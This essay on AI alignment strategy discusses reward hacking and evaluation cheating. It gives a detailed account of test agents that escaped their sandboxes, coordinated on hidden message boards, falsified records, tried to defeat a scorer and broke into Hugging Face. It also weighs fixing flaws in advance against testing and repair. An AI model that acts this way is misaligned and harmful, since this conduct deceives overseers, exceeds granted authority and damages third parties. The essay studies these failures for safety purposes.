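Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards on purpose, but companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, also write them by accident and may notice only after a model has learned from them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a mild example from OpenAI. One of the company's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar answers without them. A model trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then used that model's answers to train new models, and several of these kept mentioning creatures too.

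No designer would have thought to check for goblins in advance, so the case supports the third step of Yudkowsky's argument, though very little was at stake. OpenAI could fix this particular mistake by correcting or replacing the reward model, but any replacement would also be a proxy and might have its own oddities.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way the designers did not want. METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were doing this. Among the METR figures that MIRI reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the request helped, and a general request like this is the obvious remedy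 for a designer who can't list every trick in advance.

A year later, cheating spoiled one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR gave these tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

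The estimate depends almost entirely on what the testers do with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to writing the program. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The rule of three depends on a grader being able to tell a pass from a failure, and here the decision to count cheating as one or the other changes the result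 more than twentyfold by itself.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Most of the confidence had to come from evidence other than the test, as Littlewood and Strigini found for aircraft software.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because if OpenAI could detect and report this much cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Both judgements are reasonable, but together they make the evidence hard to use, since a fall in cheating could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its cheating better. The first judgement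 also assumes that worse tendencies would be as easy to see. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information, although METR reports that the company's review changed none of them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Less than two weeks after METR published these results, GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in a much more serious case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an AI agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in, and the instructions allowed it to do so only by exploiting that vulnerability.

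OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

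The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they began looking for another way to pass. They examined a server from which the sandboxes fetched software packages, and noticed traces of other agents there. One agent started leaving messages on the server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

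Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. They concluded that the scorer, the software that would mark their work, would disqualify a flag obtained this way, so they organised projects to deceive it. Meanwhile agents had reached the internet through the package server. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and shared them with the others.

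About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

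More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began took part in the attack. In their written reasoning, they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but concluded that it would help the other agents' research into cheating. The instructions had been clear, and agents discussed the restriction at length while looking for ways round it.

### What the agents were after

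Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's data sets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, thought instead that the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked and hoped to find records of other test runs on Hugging Face that would show them. In their view, the agents could already produce flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible.

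OpenAI had not included a check on how the agents obtained the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. But the agents had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check this. They spent days working to defeat the supposed check, and broke into another company as part of that effort.

This is stronger evidence for the third step than a simple theft of answers would be. A designer who had checked the real scorer for loopholes might have predicted a quick, harmless cheat. To predict the attack, the designer would also have had to guess what false beliefs the agents would form about the scorer and where they would look for more information.

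The incident is also relevant to Turner's view that the language models of 2025 hardly ever tampered with the reward when they cheated. The agents of July 2026 spent days looking for ways to alter the grading process and the records of their own actions. Their target was a passing score on a test, not a reward signal in training, and Wijk and colleagues found no general method that worked. Still, trying to alter the grading process resembles AIXI seizing its reward channel more than writing expected answers into a program does.

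Unlike AIXI, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, in order to get information for the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left or already thought their record would disqualify them, and pressed them to take part. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks they extended that habit to unapproved channels.

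### The assumptions that failed

The test's designers had treated the tasks as solvable, or at least as harmless if they weren't. ExploitGym had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. An impossible task looks like what Felten calls a harmless failure, because it seems able only to lower a score. But because the agent rarely gave up, such a task led it to search the whole environment for a way out.

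The designers also assumed that separate sandboxes would keep the agents apart. But the agents shared a package server, and its makers had not specifically designed it to hide one user's activity from another. The server also had previously unknown vulnerabilities, which undermined the assumption that the agents could not reach the internet. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral objected to Amber's seven keys because one way of reading the disk would expose them all. OpenAI's barriers had a similar weakness, since the agents' separation from each other and their isolation from the internet both depended on one server.

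Giving the agents more time revealed more of their ability, as intended, but OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board.

The assumption that a test's records show what happened in it is also in dispute. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI, however, states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

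### How unexpected it was

OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages between agents. These causes were connected, because the impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to explore, and exploring led them to one another. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which makes the causes sound like separate coincidences.

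Using a server as a message board was not rare under these conditions, either. Agents had done so with the same kind of server in May and again in June. In July they set up two boards within about five hours, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The large number of agents made this more likely. If each agent had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is about 86%, and the others would then only have to find it.

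Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of the problem. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

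On 4 July the agents' activity took the server down. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, blocked the paths they had used, and moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased their messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had set up new message boards by other means, and they soon found another way to reach the internet.

The second attacker trained against KataGo had also found a way round a repair, as Yudkowsky expects a strong search to do. But OpenAI could have prevented the attack without predicting its exact form. A rule like Felten's, that no boundary failure counts as harmless, would have stopped the run on 27 June. It is harder to judge how disruptive such a rule would be, because OpenAI has not said how many other alerts would have stopped a test unnecessarily.

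In this case, the small failures that Shah hoped developers would learn from did come first, over about two months, and several people at OpenAI saw some of them. But OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the message board "was not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Small failures can serve as a warning only if someone treats an odd event as evidence about the whole system before the system does serious damage.

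### Local mistakes that training made general

Many of the causes look like local mistakes that engineers can fix by patching a server, removing impossible tasks and separating the agents properly. If those were the only causes, the special case would show that the test was badly configured, not that anything was wrong with the models.

However, when OpenAI examined how it had trained the models, it found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using an interface with no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

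The second task was a mistake, because agents could not complete it with the intended tools. Training on such a task rewards only agents that go beyond those tools. OpenAI admits that its training is so large that it can't easily ensure every task is solvable in the intended way. Its later review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed their surroundings without permission increasingly often. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

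This makes it harder to tell a local mistake from a wrong design. A mistake in an ordinary software test affects the result of that test, but a model learns from a mistake in a training task and may apply the lesson elsewhere. If thousands of tasks are slightly wrong in the same way, the model can acquire a general habit that none of their designers intended. As with KataGo's misjudgement of rings, developers can't remove such a habit by correcting a line of code.

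This explanation comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review, and the outside investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen. Two trends rising together don't prove that one caused the other. OpenAI's figures also suggest that the habit depends heavily on the situation. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives customers. That drop is hard to explain if the models were determined to break in whenever they could, but it may still not be enough at scale. If one run in 100 had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 failures in every million runs.

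The incident is relevant to working products even though the test tasks were impossible by mistake. People often ask for things that can't be done with the tools or permissions they provide, and an agent that responds by looking for other tools and permissions would be a problem in ordinary use too.

### Who chose the evidence

These cases show that such failures occur, but nobody can calculate how often without systematic logs of incidents and a count of the runs in which nothing happened. Companies decide which incidents to disclose, and dramatic incidents are more likely to become public than minor ones. The Hugging Face attack is less subject to this selection than most, because the victim announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents that escaped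 their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers study the most serious.

The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI set its dates and could redact confidential details. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

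The amount of material was a greater difficulty. The investigators had six days to go through over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account of the agents' motive is the best available, but it is less certain than the break-in itself.

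The agents found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, and they worked faster and in greater numbers than a human team could. But they misjudged the scorer, sometimes got into conflicts with one another, and never achieved their main aim in the period under investigation, so the incident isn't an example of intelligence beyond the human level in general either. The search was strong because so many agents kept trying for days and shared their results. This supports the second step for existing systems. Yudkowsky's expectation that a more capable system would find worse cases remains an extrapolation.

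### A fault found before release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the results of its own tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

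NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model showed less "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Jain also said that safety involves a trade-off. The research model in the Hugging Face incident rarely gave up either. These two cases make it reasonable to suspect that persistence causes models to exceed their authority, but they can't establish it.

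This decision is better evidence for Shah's view than the events of June and July are. The fault was common enough to appear in tests, and OpenAI accepted a commercial cost because of it. But the company already had good reason to look for agents that exceeded their authority, so the fault was hardly unforeseen. OpenAI's public account also gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard or how strict the standard was.

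A fault in an AI model can do harm before the model is released. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release, and it did the damage during a test. If a model can act on other computers, its test environment needs to be safe even if the model is unsafe.

The next model may also be harder to judge. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is remarkably aware of when it is being evaluated and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. When a model like that passes a test, its developers can't be sure it would behave the same way in use. They can still learn from a failure, because the model misbehaved even though it may have known they were watching.

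## Fixing flaws in advance against testing and repair

When OpenAI's testers found that GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its authority, the company shelved the model and could still try again. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, an AI that thinks better than all people put together. If that attempt fails, they expect the AI to kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

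If an AI's serious failures will come without smaller versions first, developers must remove flaws from its design before those flaws have done any harm. If smaller versions will come first, developers can wait to see which flaws matter and spend their time on those.

### One attempt

The book divides the future of AI into Before and After. Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everybody or to resist people who try to change its goals. After, some AI could do both if it preferred to. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers must do the alignment work Before, but need the alignment to hold After.

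They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. People could first test him by making him the pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching him and could still beat him up and refuse him the real job. A man who behaves well there might behave differently once he could order the army to intimidate parliament. AIXI raised the same difficulty, since it obeys its programmers as long as a takeover has a lower expected reward than obedience.

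Researchers could test an AI by tricking it into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one that worries them. They also think that being told about a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity to take over. That prediction would depend on a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and the theory would not get a real test until the AI had that opportunity.

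*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the three kinds of engineering that the book draws on. A space probe's defects may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a reaction that feeds itself can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security has to hold in every unusual case that an intelligent attacker might find, and a superintelligent system could itself be the attacker.

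Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars and apparently crashed. Until a craft enters the Martian atmosphere, he writes, its engineers have only approximated the conditions it will meet. Investigators thought the most likely cause of the loss was a jolt when the lander's legs unfolded, which made sensors signal a touchdown. The software then switched off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers had tested the legs on Earth with the sensors wired wrongly and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. These details are less favourable to the book's argument, because although the mission had only one attempt, it probably failed due to a flaw that a second ground test could have exposed.

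Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. They say this takes a solid understanding of the system and strong predictive theories, and that AI researchers have neither.

In their most interesting example, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy humanity if it fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which predict almost everything they can measure. The only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the laws don't explain. A regulator would have to refuse the bargain because of these anomalies, despite the laws' many successful predictions. The refusal would be correct, because Newton's laws fail at speeds close to that of light.

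This is Yudkowsky's argument about special cases applied to a scientific theory. Mercury's orbit showed that Newton's theory was false, but not which projects the error would ruin. Newton's laws were still accurate enough for building bridges and predicting tides, and a regulator would have been wrong to also ban those projects. To decide which projects to ban, the regulator would have needed to know how much the new conditions differed from the old ones. Critics of the book mostly disagree with it about how large that difference is for AI.

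### How clean the break would be

Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in *Asterisk*, that the claim that developers get only one attempt depends on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go abruptly from below human ability to far above it. She thinks continuous progress, even if fairly quick, would give them more than one. She complains that the book under review gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and she disagrees.

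Kraus makes a similar objection. He doesn't see why there should be a sharp line between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. Without such a line, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

The longest exchange on this point is in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI. A defender of the book argued that moving gradually from Before to After does not remove the gap, because developers still go from failures they can observe and learn from to one that kills them, and their methods have to work on both sides. A sceptic replied that the two sides might still be alike in the ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

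An alignment researcher in the discussion, apparently Barak himself, thought the story of Bob should include many Bobs. Developers already use AIs for short, well-defined coding tasks. Later models will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. Some Bob would be a real mayor and then run a province before any Bob ran a country. The book's story would require every Bob to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He found that very unlikely and expected to see increasingly large failures along the way.

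His opponents had two answers. The first was that an AI planning a takeover would be foolish to reveal itself early, so its good behaviour in lesser jobs is weak evidence that it is safe. Another participant had already allowed that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might attempt a takeover anyway if it expected a more powerful AI to replace it, which would give people a warning. The second answer was that if developers train away every case of scheming they can detect, only the cases they can't detect will remain, and a single one at the last level of capability would be enough for a takeover.

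A little arithmetic separates the two disagreements. Let c be the chance that one generation of models shows a flaw clearly enough for developers to repair it. If there are k generations before the flaw can cause a catastrophe, and their chances are independent, the chance t of catching it in time is

t = 1 − (1 − c)<sup>k</sup>

If c is 30%, t is 66% after three generations and 97% after ten. The speed of progress affects k, so Collier is right that it matters, but Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about c. If a flaw appears only when an AI has a real opportunity to take over, c is zero for every earlier generation, and t is zero however many there are. This is why Yudkowsky can say that his argument doesn't need fast takeoff. It does need c to be very close to zero for some important flaws, and nobody has measured that.

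Progress has also been faster than Barak's side of the exchange assumed. The researcher estimated that the length of task an AI can complete was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, AIs would take five years to go from hour-long tasks to thousand-hour ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months, which is eightfold growth a year and shortens the interval to a little over three years.

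The chances are also not independent, because a company that explains away one failure is more likely to explain away the next. The same researcher admitted that people might do this, and that humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all". In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble and the tests went on. This fits the researcher's description better than the book's idea of a single attempt.

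### What MIRI's research produced

MIRI made the most sustained attempt to fix the flaws of advanced AI before anyone had built it. Its researchers did not expect to write a safe AI straight away. Arbital advised them to build a shared library of ideas whose consequences they understood, and to assume that each new proposal would fail.

"Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" is an example of the work on MIRI's list of publications. It deals with mathematical facts that a reasoner lacks the time to work out. For example, the number written as a tower of a thousand 3s, each the exponent of the one below, has a definite first digit, but no computer could find it. A sensible reasoner should still give a probability of about 30.1% that the digit is 1, because that is how often numbers of this sort begin with 1. The paper describes an algorithm whose probabilities converge on such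 values.

"Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models" starts from a defect of AIXI, which reasons about the world as if from outside it, whereas a real machine is a small part of the world it has to understand. The paper tries to state precisely what it would mean for such a machine to learn and to pursue goals, and it leaves both problems open.

The programme's best-known result is logical induction, a 2016 algorithm that generalised the work on mathematical uncertainty but is far too slow to use. Its probabilities behave like prices that no efficient betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk.

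MIRI's researchers were also good at finding flaws in proposals. One proposal, utility indifference, adjusts an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. According to Arbital, a strong candidate for a job in the field would spot that this is not reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to rewrite itself would have no reason to keep the adjustment.

By Arbital's standard, the programme achieved some of its aims. It did not produce a design that developers could use, and the AI industry meanwhile turned instead to large networks that learn from data. In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, much of it unpublished. In December 2020 it told its supporters that this work had largely failed, in the sense that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort.

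Kraus quotes an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky, ostensibly an April Fool's joke: "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". At the start of 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The 2025 book accordingly calls for governments to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. Collier reports that its proposal would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

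The people who argued hardest for fixing flaws in advance came to believe they could not do it in the time available. Their failure is evidence that such fixes are slow to find and often don't succeed, which matters when deciding how much to spend on them. But it doesn't show that testing and repair will work.

### Guarantees

Other researchers hope to get proofs about AI systems without first understanding how a mind works. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the AI will meet the specification in every situation the model allows, or that it will fail with at most a stated probability.

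For the coding agent that maintains an electricity grid, the world model would describe how lines and generators fail, and the specification might cap the chance of a blackout. The verifier would reject any code that raised the chance above that cap, so nobody would need to foresee specific tricks, such as loosening the shutdown limits or tampering with the simulator. This makes the approach attractive to someone who accepts the third step of Yudkowsky's argument.

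The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The developers can then show only that the overall risk is at most about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the model is incomplete. Verified compilers and distributed systems had the same weakness, even though they ran in far simpler environments.

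Critics such as Andrew Dickson, who wrote about the limits of formal verification in 2024, argue that nobody can model people, living cells or whole societies well enough to prove much about what an AI will do to them. This is a strong objection to trying to prove that a general-purpose assistant will never cause serious harm. It is weaker for power grids and software, where engineers already have usable models. Formal verification may therefore help engineers fix some flaws in advance, but not those in the systems that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

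### Which failure comes first

The Arbital commenter who wanted costs to decide priorities, apparently Paul Christiano, described the choice as between "failing because of X" and "failing because of Y". X stands for the flaws that would make an approach unworkable, and Y for those that mainly trouble people with a security mindset.

Which risk developers should reduce first can depend on how large each risk currently is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has an 80% chance of failing because of X and an independent 20% chance of failing because of Y. Its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If a year's work can halve either risk, halving X raises the chance of success to 48%, while halving Y raises it only to 18%. Once the developers have reduced X to 10%, the chance of success is 72%. Halving X again would then raise it to 76%, while halving Y would raise it to 81%.

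Christiano similarly planned to stay "relatively unconservative" about these flaws at first, then shift towards the security mindset once researchers understood which approaches could work at all. He noted that much depends on how far a solution to Y relies on the solution to X. If researchers would have to redo their work on Y after solving X, starting early wastes effort. The opposite can also be true, in which case waiting is a mistake.

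Yudkowsky thinks waiting to fix flaws is usually a mistake. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to his dialogue about ordinary paranoia, a character named Amber has invested in a company that will build drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The company plans to think about security once it has a working prototype, and Amber supposes somebody could then spend a couple of days adding passwords. Another character, Coral, answers that nobody can add robustness to a finished system, because an attacker can reach every exposed part, everything those parts interact with, and so on inwards.

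Coral also gives a numerical estimate, which is rare in this debate. She expects security to add at least two years or 50%, whichever is less, to the development time of a novel system. A two-year project would take at least three years, and one of four years or more would take at least two years longer. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound. She adds that no method can make careful work faster than careless work, because any fast way of working carefully would be faster still without the care. If several companies are racing, the one that skips security will therefore tend to finish first.

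Two readers of the dialogue offered counterexamples. One pointed out that PayPal succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, although its founders had not known at the start that fraud would be a problem. Another, who had worked in fraud prevention, said that banks accept some fraud every year as a small cost and spend much less on security than experts would like. Losses a hundred times as large would ruin the banks, but they have little reason to expect them. In both cases the company survives the early failures, sees how large they are, and can repay its customers.

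A third counterexample concerns how much work it takes to make a system secure. Coral says that a secure operating system must be robust throughout, which is why OpenBSD does far less than its popular competitors. Qubes is an operating system that runs ordinary programs in separate compartments, so that a break-in to one should not spread to the others. Roughly speaking, its designers need one small component to be correct and can leave the rest as it is. Other readers replied that this works because Qubes put security ahead of speed and convenience from the beginning, and that some attacks still cross between compartments. Even so, the example shows that with a good design, security can take much less work than fixing every part.

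### Learning from failures that people survive

Shah also objects to fixing everything in advance partly because he thinks it would take much more time and effort. He agrees that a design that stays safe even if an AI turns out far more powerful than expected is better, other things being equal, but he thinks it is an empirical question whether the world can spare the extra time and effort. Delay might also do harm if advanced AI could reduce other dangers.

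He doesn't think developers can ignore security altogether. If they rely on a detector to catch an AI before it becomes hostile, the detector has to be very reliable, because a chance failure may produce an adversary that resists correction. But a detector that misses one case in a million may be good enough if nothing is searching for that case.

AI companies make a related argument for releasing models in stages, which is known as iterative deployment. Real users find problems that testers miss, and developers can repair them while the stakes are still fairly low. Collier's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. In 2023 it tried to break up a journalist's marriage and sent the journalist jealous, angry messages. Such openly hostile behaviour is now extremely rare in chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the techniques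 used on these chatbots might not work on far more capable systems.

Other commenters on Barak's post were less impressed by the record of repair. One wanted companies to reach almost no failures on today's safety tests before building anything stronger, since their methods were supposed to work in these easier cases. Another thought even this target was dangerous, because a falling failure rate looks like progress whether or not anybody has fixed the cause. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 gives this worry some support. Engineers blocked the routes agents had used to take over a server, and the agents soon found others.

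AI systems may also make repair easier. Kraus considers this perhaps the best reason for optimism, since near-future AIs might be able to do useful alignment research without being dangerous themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find alignment techniques independently would be too capable to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. Such results are evidence of how well AI can repair known problems, but weaker evidence about flaws nobody has thought of, which are the subject of Yudkowsky's third step.

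### A rule for deciding

Developers could compare the two strategies with a simple rule. Fix a flaw now if

F < s × p × (1 − t) × L

Here F is the full cost of the fix, including delay; s is the chance that the fix works; and p is the chance that use of the system will expose the flaw. As before, t is the chance that developers catch the problem in time, and L is the loss if they don't. Without the fix, the expected loss is p × (1 − t) × L. The fix removes that loss with probability s, so the right-hand side is what the fix saves on average.

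The first example is Amber's drones, with invented numbers. A thief might trick the drones into handing out money. Fixing the flaw would cost $200,000 and work 90% of the time. There is a 50% chance that somebody finds the flaw, and the company could lose $2 million. Coral asks about safeguards that would limit the damage, such as staff checking printed receipts against the accounts every day. If t, the chance of catching the fraud in time, were 95%, the fix would save 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $45,000, on average, and the company should wait. Amber admits that the company has no such safeguards. If t is only 20%, the fix saves $720,000 on average and the company should pay for it. The fix breaks even when t is about 78%.

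The other case is a flaw that might let an advanced AI escape human control. Suppose L is $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, and p is 10%.

| Chance the fix works (s) | Chance of catching it in time (t) | Cost of the fix (F) | Expected saving | Fix now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | $500 billion | $100 billion | no |
| 20% | 10% | $500 billion | $1,800 billion | yes |
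| 2% | 10% | $500 billion | $180 billion | no |
| 20% | 95% | $50 billion | $100 billion | yes |

The answer changes three times although p and L stay the same. The first row resembles the view of people who expect plenty of warning, and the second resembles Yudkowsky's view in 2017. Both sides accept that the loss could be enormous. They disagree much more about whether developers will see the problem in time, whether anyone knows a working fix, and what it would cost.

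MIRI's present position is close to the third row. The fix will probably fail, so it is not worth its price, but the danger remains. Without a fix, the expected loss in that row is 0.1 × 0.9 × $100 trillion, or $9 trillion. If running the AI is worth less than that, it is better not to run it, an option that a developer would miss by applying the rule only to fixes.

Some people object to putting a price on human extinction. If L is infinite, the rule recommends every fix with any chance of working, and so it can't tell a developer which to do first. It still works if F is measured in the same terms as the loss. Let f be the amount by which working on this flaw raises the chance of a catastrophe from some other cause. L then appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

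f < s × p × (1 − t)

The right-hand side is 0.1% with the figures in the first row, so a fix that delayed other safety work enough to add more than 0.1 percentage points of risk would do more harm than good. With the figures in the second row, the limit is 1.8 percentage points. This is Christiano's argument in symbols, and it applies even to someone who would pay any amount of money to prevent extinction.

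The rule's main weakness as an answer to Yudkowsky is that it treats each flaw separately. Felten's harmless failures are dangerous because attackers combine them, so a flaw with a tiny p may matter a great deal when combined with another. One fix is also worth little while other fatal flaws remain. In Coral's example, the odds against a project are a million to one, and advice that improves them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to one. The rule also ignores the effort of estimating its terms, which for OpenBSD's auditors would have taken more work than the fix.

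### Positions in between

Yudkowsky exempts word processors from his strict standard. In the sequel, Coral extends the exemption to any software that handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone, saying it is probably better to fix bugs there as they appear. Her only caveat is that it takes some skill to know which software is harmless. For instance, silent damage to a company's records might go unnoticed for a month and then ruin the company.

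Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observed in his 2021 post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people who assume the worst about an AI often do so for different reasons. Some expect the AI to work against them, in which case it would seek out the worst case. Others find the worst case easier to reason about than the average one, since nobody knows what an average future AI would be like.

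These reasons support different conclusions. The first is a prediction that p is close to 1 for any flaw the AI can find. The second supports a research method. Because the problem is clear, a researcher may study an AI that exploits every weakness, without believing that developers must remove every weakness before they go on. Much of MIRI's early work makes more sense as this kind of research than as a list of necessary repairs.

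Another compromise is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make one before a frontier training run continues. A developer could meet the requirement by removing a flaw, by showing that other safeguards would contain the damage, or by showing that monitors would catch it in time. A safety case therefore does not oblige developers to fix every theoretical flaw, but it does put the burden of proof on them, so they may not assume that t is high without supporting the claim.

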